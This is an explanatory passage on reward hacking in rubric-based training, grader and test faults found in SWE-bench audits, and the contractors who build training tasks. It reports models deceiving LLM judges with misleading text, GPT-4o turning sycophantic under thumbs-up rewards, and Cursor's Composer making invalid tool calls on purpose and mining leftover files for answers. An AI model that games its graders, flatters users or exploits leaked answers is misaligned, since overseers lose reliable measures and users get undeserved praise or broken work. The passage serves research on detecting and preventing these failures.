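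Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at what a model learns from a weak judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

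With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share of new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept rising, but more and more of it was for criteria that the policy hadn't met. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

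The researchers sorted 53,447 of these errors into three types of similar size. The earlier rubric for the user with black stools can illustrate them:

- A criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. An answer asks about other medicines but not blood thinners, and gets the points for both.
- The judge fills in something the answer only implies. The answer calls the symptom serious, and the judge gives credit for explaining internal bleeding.
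- The judge accepts something on roughly the right topic. Advice to take ibuprofen with food passes as advice to stop taking it.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, and the mix of error types was almost the same. Rubric writers can reduce the first type of error by splitting criteria into single requirements, but they can't do much about a judge that is too lenient.

Training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, didn't solve the whole problem. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so an answer could gain points for extra claims but couldn't lose points for false or irrelevant ones.

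GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues but produced the best HealthBench score of the five judges in *Judging the Judges*. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o-mini also graded that test, though regrading with another company's model gave similar rankings. Another is that Mahmoud and colleagues required a verdict on each criterion, whereas Liu, Harrington and colleagues had the judge read the whole rubric and give one score. A judge that makes many errors on single criteria may still give a reasonable overall score.

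### A policy that deceived its judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether judges that reason before scoring give a better training signal. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller judges, some that reasoned in writing first and others that scored immediately. They then used those judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

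Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually earned high rewards from that judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics didn't prevent it, although they raised the agreement of a judge with 14 billion parameters from 87.8 to 89.7 (100 is perfect). A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters had almost the same agreement, 89.3, but training with it produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will work once training rewards a policy for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

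When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and had learned to get high scores by writing text that misled the judge. It used the same strategy in every example. The researchers reworded the judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still gave high scores.

The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, this small policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and close to OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought training had gone very well. LLM judges had taken over the job of reading outputs, but people found the problem by reading them themselves.

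### Small policies and borrowed judges

Most of these experiments used small models, and most measured success with another LLM judge:

| Experiment | Policy, in billions of parameters | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues | 175 | Crowdworkers, reward models, multiple choice |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 7 | GPT-4o-mini with physicians' rubrics, multiple choice |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 7 | LLM judges, some with human-written rubrics, and answer keys |
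| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | GPT-4.1, and physicians' and other experts' rubrics |
| Liu, Harrington and colleagues | 4 | GPT-4o-mini with physicians' rubrics, multiple choice |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, with checks at 14 and 32 | Three stronger LLM judges |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 4 to 8 | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 |

The policy's size may matter less for the failures than for the gains. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of undeserved credit rose by about 25 points each time, as it had with the smaller policy. It is harder to guess whether a much larger policy would gain as much from a rubric, since it may already meet most of the rubric's criteria.

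The choice of measure is the more serious problem. *Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini as both the training judge and the test judge, so a policy that had learned to get undeserved high scores from it would also have scored higher on the test. Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem, and they show smaller gains. In work by Rezaei and colleagues, training on experts' rubrics raised the rubric score from 33.6 to 39.2 but GPQA Diamond accuracy only from 34.7% to 36.2%. Some of that difference is to be expected, because multiple-choice questions can't measure most of what a rubric covers.

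Using a stronger judge for the test helps, provided it doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a policy every 20 steps with both its training judge and a stronger model from another family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. It cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". If an output fools both judges equally, no gap appears, and the Llama policy fooled judges from two different tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training judge a known bias, so the researchers know which mistake to look for in the policy without relying on a better judge.

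Researchers still check some of these measurements against human judgements. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders, which is about how well human graders agree with one another in comparable work. But those checks cover only criteria that people had already written, so they can't reveal a fault that no criterion mentions.

### From preference labels back to a rubric

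OpenAI has run the swap in reverse, starting from human ratings and recovering written criteria. The method that Sodhi and colleagues used to compare ordinary users with policy experts is called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). A model writes candidate rubrics, and an LLM judge applies each one to pairs of answers that a reward model has already scored. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that bring the judge closest to the reward model:

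$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\text{ beats }y_2\mid\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of winning and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.09. If the judge gives it 20%, the divergence is 0.83. So a rubric is penalized far more when the judge using it reverses a clear preference than when the judge favors the same answer less strongly.

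The rubrics show what each group's ratings taught the reward model. For ordinary users, it scored answers higher when they confidently confirmed the user's premise, and it tended to penalise caution. For the policy experts, it favoured short refusals and direct answers, and penalised false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the ordinary users' preferences could produce a model that flatters people, even though nobody had told those users to reward flattery. A team that wrote its own rubric would probably not have rewarded flattery, but might also have missed some of what users rightly value.

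A reward model for web pages preferred a page with an attractive layout and broken buttons to a less attractive page with the same content. The human raters had compared the pages' appearance, so the recovered rubric put little weight on whether a page worked.

For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in people's choices, which makes the pattern easier to describe. But they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, which favours the rubrics trained to match it, so the result doesn't show that those rubrics predict people's choices better.

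Even the better rubrics disagreed with the reward model on about one pair in four. Some of what the reward model had learned from people may be hard to put into words, or too varied for the single rubric that ARGO writes for all kinds of request. Adding detail didn't seem to help. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had elaborate caps and overrides, but later, more accurate ones dropped most of these and left more to the judge.

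If developers could edit such a rubric, they could remove the flattery and keep the rest of what was learned from people's ratings. Sodhi and colleagues haven't yet shown that this works. To test it, they would have to train a policy on the edited rubric and check that the flattery disappears without introducing a new fault.

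## Cases in which people had to repair a grader

Sodhi and colleagues warned in 2026 that training on ordinary users' preferences could produce a model that flatters people. OpenAI had already released such a model in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Its responses favored pleasing users, even when that meant confirming their doubts, feeding their anger or urging them to act on impulse.

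### A reward from the thumbs-up button

During training, OpenAI scores responses with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

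This can happen even if nobody touches the primary reward. Imagine a user who plans to resign tomorrow without any savings. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.4 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.3 on the thumbs signal, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.5, it loses by 1.00 to 1.05, and training starts to favour flattery. (The numbers are only an illustration, as OpenAI didn't give its weights.)

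The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the user trial measured thumbs-up rates, which answers people preferred and how much they used the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all three, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

The best warning came from people who read the outputs. OpenAI has expert testers talk with each model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages it. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the model.

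The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many people worked on these fixes or how many testers had raised concerns.

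OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, which dealt mainly with review, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some users try models early, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. OpenAI didn't say whether it had kept the thumbs signal.

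### A preference reward with a time limit

DeepSeek had a problem similar to the one with GPT-4o, but with a signal that came from a model instead of people. It trained R1's helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek then trained a policy against that reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes such failures to systematic biases or errors in the reward model, but doesn't identify the ones responsible here.

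DeepSeek could see the fault because the programming problems had tests that didn't depend on the reward model. Writing and advice have no comparable outside measure, so the same fault would be harder to spot there.

DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage. This took less work than finding and correcting the bias, which would have required new comparisons and retraining the reward model. But the reward model was still biased, so somebody has to decide when to stop training and recheck that decision whenever the policy or the prompts change.

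Over the whole second stage, R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The limit therefore seems to have prevented serious harm. However, the first 1,300 steps used only reasoning tasks, so the Codeforces rating could have risen during those steps and fallen afterwards.

### Broken tool calls and goblins

Two accounts from 2026 describe rewards that developers had to rewrite or remove. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model partly on real use. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and the company can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the model exploited two details of this system.

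Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally left any example with an invalid call out of training. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. The likely reason is that training discouraged attempts similar to those that had failed on hard tasks, but did nothing to discourage invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

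Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made to a user's code. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues couldn't just penalise questions, since a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, so the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but they don't report the new formula or how many hours the fix took.

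Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when the model serves real users, who complain if their work doesn't get done. The GPT-4o update suggests a limit to this argument, because the users' own approval rewarded the fault. The argument is more convincing for code, because a programmer soon finds out that an edit doesn't work, whereas a person may never learn that praise was undeserved.

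Cursor had to make more repairs when it trained a later version of Composer on software-generated tasks. For some of these, an agent deleted a feature from a working project, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the project's existing tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. The environment contained part of the answer in both cases, though the tests themselves may have been sound. Cursor found the shortcuts with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

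*Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains OpenAI's second case, in which its models developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

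The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff investigated it again. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality at the time, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins in them. Staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and nobody had intended it to favor goblins.

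OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the model's outputs had probably gone back into training as examples to imitate, which would have spread the habit. To fix this, OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time staff found the cause, so they had to add an instruction to Codex to stop the model mentioning goblins. OpenAI retired the personality about four months after the first check.

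A reward that made answers slightly too confident would be harder to detect than one that produced goblins, which are easy to notice and count. Even an error in the training system itself can go unnoticed for a long time, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* shows. The error it describes exposed about 8% of one Claude model's written reasoning to the reward function and also affected two other models. Published cases include only failures that someone noticed and chose to disclose, so the typical failure may be quite different. Audits give a better idea of how often graders fail, because reviewers also examine graders that nobody has complained about.

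### Tests that reject correct fixes

The most thoroughly audited graders are the unit tests in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task pairs a bug report or request with the tests that programmers submitted alongside their own solution. SWE-bench measures finished models, but developers build training tasks from the same kind of material, as DeepSeek did with its bug fixes. The benchmark's faults are therefore a reasonable guide to faults in training tasks that nobody has reviewed as closely.

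In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to check 1,699 of the tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test and train the developers. Three developers then judged each task separately, rating on a scale from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

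Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. One task was to fix a function in the scikit-learn library that ignored one of its options. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see, so even a sensible fix had almost no chance of passing.

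OpenAI admits that its rule probably removed too many tasks. If the three reviewers' judgements had been fully independent, each would have needed to flag only 27% of tasks for the combined figure to reach 61%. Still, after the cleaning, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks OpenAI selected from those that passed. Easier tasks explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

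Three reviewers approved each task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but they missed many bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. About 36% of the audited tasks had tests that demanded a particular implementation, and about 19% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed immediately.

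These were the tasks most likely to have bad tests, so 59.4% is far too high an estimate for the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would have bad tests. Epoch AI estimated the share at roughly 5% to 10%, and noted that a looser standard would put it near the bottom of that range. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much a programmer should be able to infer from a short bug report and the surrounding code.

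A test that is too strict can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Human-written tests also let incorrect solutions through. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 solutions from three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that programmers changed when they made the original fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's existing tests, 7.8% of the solutions failed.

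They then had a model write tests to reveal differences between each solution and the programmers' own fix, and found differences in 29.6% of cases. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. One of the wrong solutions was for a mathematics library that reported imaginary coordinates for ordinary points when a certain setting was off. The tool's fix skipped the check altogether under that setting, so the library would now accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

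The large undecided group shows how hard it is to repair a grader when nobody has written down exactly what the software should do. Wang and colleagues counted only the solutions that were certainly wrong, and estimated that about 11% of passing solutions were incorrect.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate with a more aggressive method. A model wrote plausible but wrong solutions, then wrote new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, or about 20%, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 solutions that would fail on a password stored as a number.

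Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 sets that rejected valid alternatives because the tests were too closely tied to the programmers' fix. They corrected these sets by hand. Leaving those 53 tasks out lowers the share of rejected solutions to about 15%, which may be the safer figure.

Code that passes every reasonable test may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. They judged more than correctness, so the rejection rate is not the share of fixes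 that were wrong. METR also notes that the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer could have.

### Checking the replacement

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Later that year it audited those tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

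This time models did more of the checking. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

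| OpenAI's audit | Tasks people reviewed | Reviewers per task | Individual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 | At least 6 | At least 828 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

OpenAI doesn't report how long the 7,355 reviews took. At 30 minutes each, which is only a guess, they would have taken about 3,700 hours. Applying the 2024 procedure to the 24,667 software repair tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2 would require about 74,000 reviews. This workload helps explain why developers have models check most of their training tasks.

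Models may be worse at finding tests that are too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, engineers most often chose this as the main fault, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The initial filter may also have missed weak tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a weak test lets a bad solution pass. If so, some of the weakest tests are among the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag and the engineers never reviewed.

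## What interviews and reporting show about the paid work

OpenAI audited those benchmark tasks long after developers had started using them, but companies that build training tasks for AI laboratories try to find the same faults before delivery. Barber and Denain give the most detailed public account of this checking, based on interviews with 18 people published in early 2026. They interviewed nine people on calls and nine by text or email. Some of the 18 worked at "neolabs", newer developers such as Cursor.

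### Who builds the tasks

Many environments come from start-ups that make nothing else. These compete with data vendors such as Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake, which recruit contractors and sell what they produce to AI developers. One founder said the vendors' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a big project faster than a laboratory could hire. The vendors used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too, so a laboratory can switch its spending from ratings to tasks without changing supplier. This makes it hard to tell from a vendor's customer list what kind of work people are doing.

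Laboratories also build environments themselves, and one founder had noticed "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building in-house avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps training priorities confidential. Software companies are natural partners because they know the unusual cases in their own products. Barber and Denain mention OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe, but they are guessing that such partners often help build tasks.

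Coding is still a large part of the market. Office work, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record, is one of the main areas of growth. Maths work may be shrinking because, although maths tasks are easy to make, training on them improves other abilities less.

### What a task costs

Prices vary a great deal, and the interviewees could give only rough ranges:

| Item | Typical price |
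|---|---|
| Working copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| One contract, per quarter | Often six or seven figures |

The figure for website copies comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a sale that lets the builder supply other laboratories too.

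One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Even the cheapest task costs far more than a preference label. Christiano and colleagues could have bought about 28,000 comparisons of video clips for $200 in 2017, by their estimate of labour costs.

Training on a task costs money too. Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. Barber and Denain infer that cheap, low-quality tasks may waste that computation. If a laboratory buys ten tasks at $200 each and three are broken, roughly the share that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, it loses $600 on the tasks and $7,200 on computation. It could have paid up to $780 more for each of the ten tasks and been no worse off, if that had prevented the faults. Mechanize benefits if customers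 accept this reasoning, and its estimate may not fit other developers' training runs. But the reasoning still holds if computation costs much more than the task, which is plausible at the lower end of the price range.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of it went to copied applications or exclusive rights. DeepSeek used about 85,000 tasks to train V3.2's agents. Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed, and computation remains the larger expense. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026 is around $19 billion.

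### Checking for shortcuts

Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a task. A model may search the web for the solution, or look through a code repository for later versions that already fix the bug. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for such shortcuts. Models had become less likely to exploit graders over the previous year, but buyers still worried about reward hacking more than anything else.

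Setting a task's difficulty also takes work. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so some builders have a second annotator attempt it without seeing the answer.

Even a task that meets this standard can be an inefficient way to train. With a 2% success rate and 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1, the chance that every attempt fails is

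$$0.98^{16}\approx 0.72$$

In those cases the model learns nothing from the comparison. With 64 attempts, the chance of this falls to about 27%, but the laboratory pays for four times as many attempts. At the other extreme, a laboratory might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so it has to keep buying harder tasks.

The builders' main difficulty is keeping quality up as they grow. One founder said that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a neolab asked how anyone could make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". A researcher at a laboratory complained that many builders use a model to code websites, which turn out buggy and useless for training.

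In people who write tasks, interviewees valued knowledge of the field and skill at prompting above expertise in machine learning. One thought that a very heavy user of a coding tool might know more than an AI researcher about what models can't yet do. Both the founders who sell tasks and the researchers who buy them said that quality is scarce. The founders have a commercial reason to say so, but audits of SWE-bench also found many faults in tests that nobody had written for sale.

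### Several hours on one prompt

Dzieza (2026), in a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, interviewed more than 30 contractors in this business. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One contractor, Katya, had moved from journalism to marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work there too. She joined a project at Mercor on which hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, the ideal answer to it and a detailed checklist that defined that answer. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

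Projects like this divide the work into narrow tasks. Some people write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and some use them to score a model's answers. Others write the ideal answer, or a step-by-step account of how they reached it, worded like a chatbot's reasoning. Laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for prompts that their models fail, so contractors must first find such a prompt, called a "stumper". One worker trying to stump models with requests for inventory dashboards found it much harder than it sounds.

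The largest projects resemble the environments that start-ups sell. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants or lawyers invents a company and produces a hundred or more documents for it, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. One team invented a mining firm that was thinking of entering the data-centre business. After several 16-hour days, the team passes its documents to another group, which uses them to write prompts that a model can't handle, new rubrics and ideal answers.

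Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing such criteria to designing the bar exam. The comparison fits the skill involved, but people who write bar exams probably have more time. The worker with the dashboards had eight hours per task at first, then five, then three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked two chatbots how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written.

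Data vendors forbid this because they charge for verified human expertise. Her account suggests that vendors cause some of the cheating by cutting the time allowed. The cheating also complicates experiments that compare human-written rubrics with model-written ones, because a model may have written part of a rubric that a vendor sells as human work.

### Contractors who still read chats

Writing criteria hasn't replaced rating. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several responses. This resembles the procedure Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020, when they had raters write down an interpretation before judging.

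The contractors' guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and the documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop describing itself as if it were human. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for judgements like these. Paid raters who are told to look for flattery can also mark it down, unlike the users whose thumbs-up ratings contributed to flattery in GPT-4o.

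OpenAI removes usernames and filters conversations for personal details, but it admits that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. This partly answers the question that the training reports leave open. It shows that at least two of the leading developers were still examining individual outputs in September 2026, but not how many ratings they collect.

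Other accounts describe similar work. Nieman Lab interviewed Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who signed up with Scale AI's platform Outlier after seeing a post in spring 2024. She reviews real, anonymised chats in 30-minute blocks and rates the model's responses with a rubric. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, developers want journalists for what is effectively editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate. Katya's second project at Mercor was also rating. She scored chatbots on whether they followed instructions and got the tone right in what seemed to be conversations with real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English.

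None of this shows what share of human hours goes into rating rather than writing rubrics or building environments. Vendors publish headcounts but don't break down hours by type of work, and headcounts are a poor substitute for hours. Suppose that in one week, 500 people each rate chats for 30 hours, and 1,000 people each write rubrics for ten hours before their project pauses. The raters have then worked 15,000 hours and the rubric writers 10,000, although there are twice as many rubric writers. Reporters also can't randomly sample contractors who have signed confidentiality agreements.

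### From 40 contractors to 30,000

InstructGPT's researchers hired about 40 people. Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the 40 worked for one developer on one method, while Mercor's 30,000 work for many clients and some label videos or record speech.

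The vendors advertise their workers' credentials, but InstructGPT's contractors were well educated too. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 had a degree, including seven with a master's, and none had a doctorate. More recently, laboratories have asked for particular professions. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that Mercor was paying doctors and lawyers, and that OpenAI was reportedly working with music students from Juilliard and former investment bankers. Handshake, a careers platform for students, recruited more than 1,000 trainers in six months for what it calls the top five laboratories, according to Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, a summary of a Bloomberg report.

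Some generalists lost their jobs during the same period. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off at least 500 people who trained its chatbot Grok. The company told staff that it was cutting back on generalist tutors and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. WIRED reported that month that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, had cut more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products. The Google case is weaker evidence of a move to specialists, because the cuts came during a dispute over pay and conditions and some of the contractors had advanced degrees.

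Vendors still recruit generalists. Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, reprints a November 2026 email from Mercor. In it, Mercor invites people from any field to write prompts and reference answers, grade a model's output and flag places where the model is confidently wrong. Applicants need no particular credential, and most contracts of this kind have paid $40 to $70 an hour.

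Pay has risen for at least some workers. Contractors who helped train OpenAI's systems when ChatGPT was new earned from $15 an hour, without benefits. Partika's projects on Outlier mostly paid $17 to $20. Handshake's trainers earn $30 to $160, and Mercor pays poets $150, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Surge offers up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capitalists.

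High hourly rates don't guarantee much income. Horgan quotes a New York Times report that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or two to three hours' work at the generalist rate. Individual earnings vary widely, though, and Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

Unpaid time lowers the real rate further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British trainer, John, who earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work over three months but nothing for 12 hours of training. His pay averaged $11.25 an hour over all 48 hours, below the national minimum wage. Some of Mercor's contractors told Dzieza that they stopped the clock and kept working for free because they feared losing their place if a task took too long.

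### Have labelers become architects?

Scale AI's account of *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper by its own researchers, presents the move to rubrics as a promotion for people from "a simple preference labeler to an expert architect of the evaluation criteria". Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, predicts more broadly in Conversations with Tyler that knowledge workers will move from repetitive analysis to building environments.

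Both companies profit from this view. Scale AI sells data that contractors produce, so it gains when laboratories believe that good criteria need experts. Mercor has to persuade laboratories to buy expertise and professionals to sell it, and it would benefit greatly from a future in which everyone builds environments. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $500 million by September 2025, according to *Feeding the machine* (2025), a Verge article.

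Still, the claim has some merit. A doctor who writes that an answer must mention internal bleeding contributes knowledge that a choice between two answers conveys only indirectly. The criterion can also be reused without the doctor. The contractors on Katya's first project did this kind of work, and she enjoyed it.

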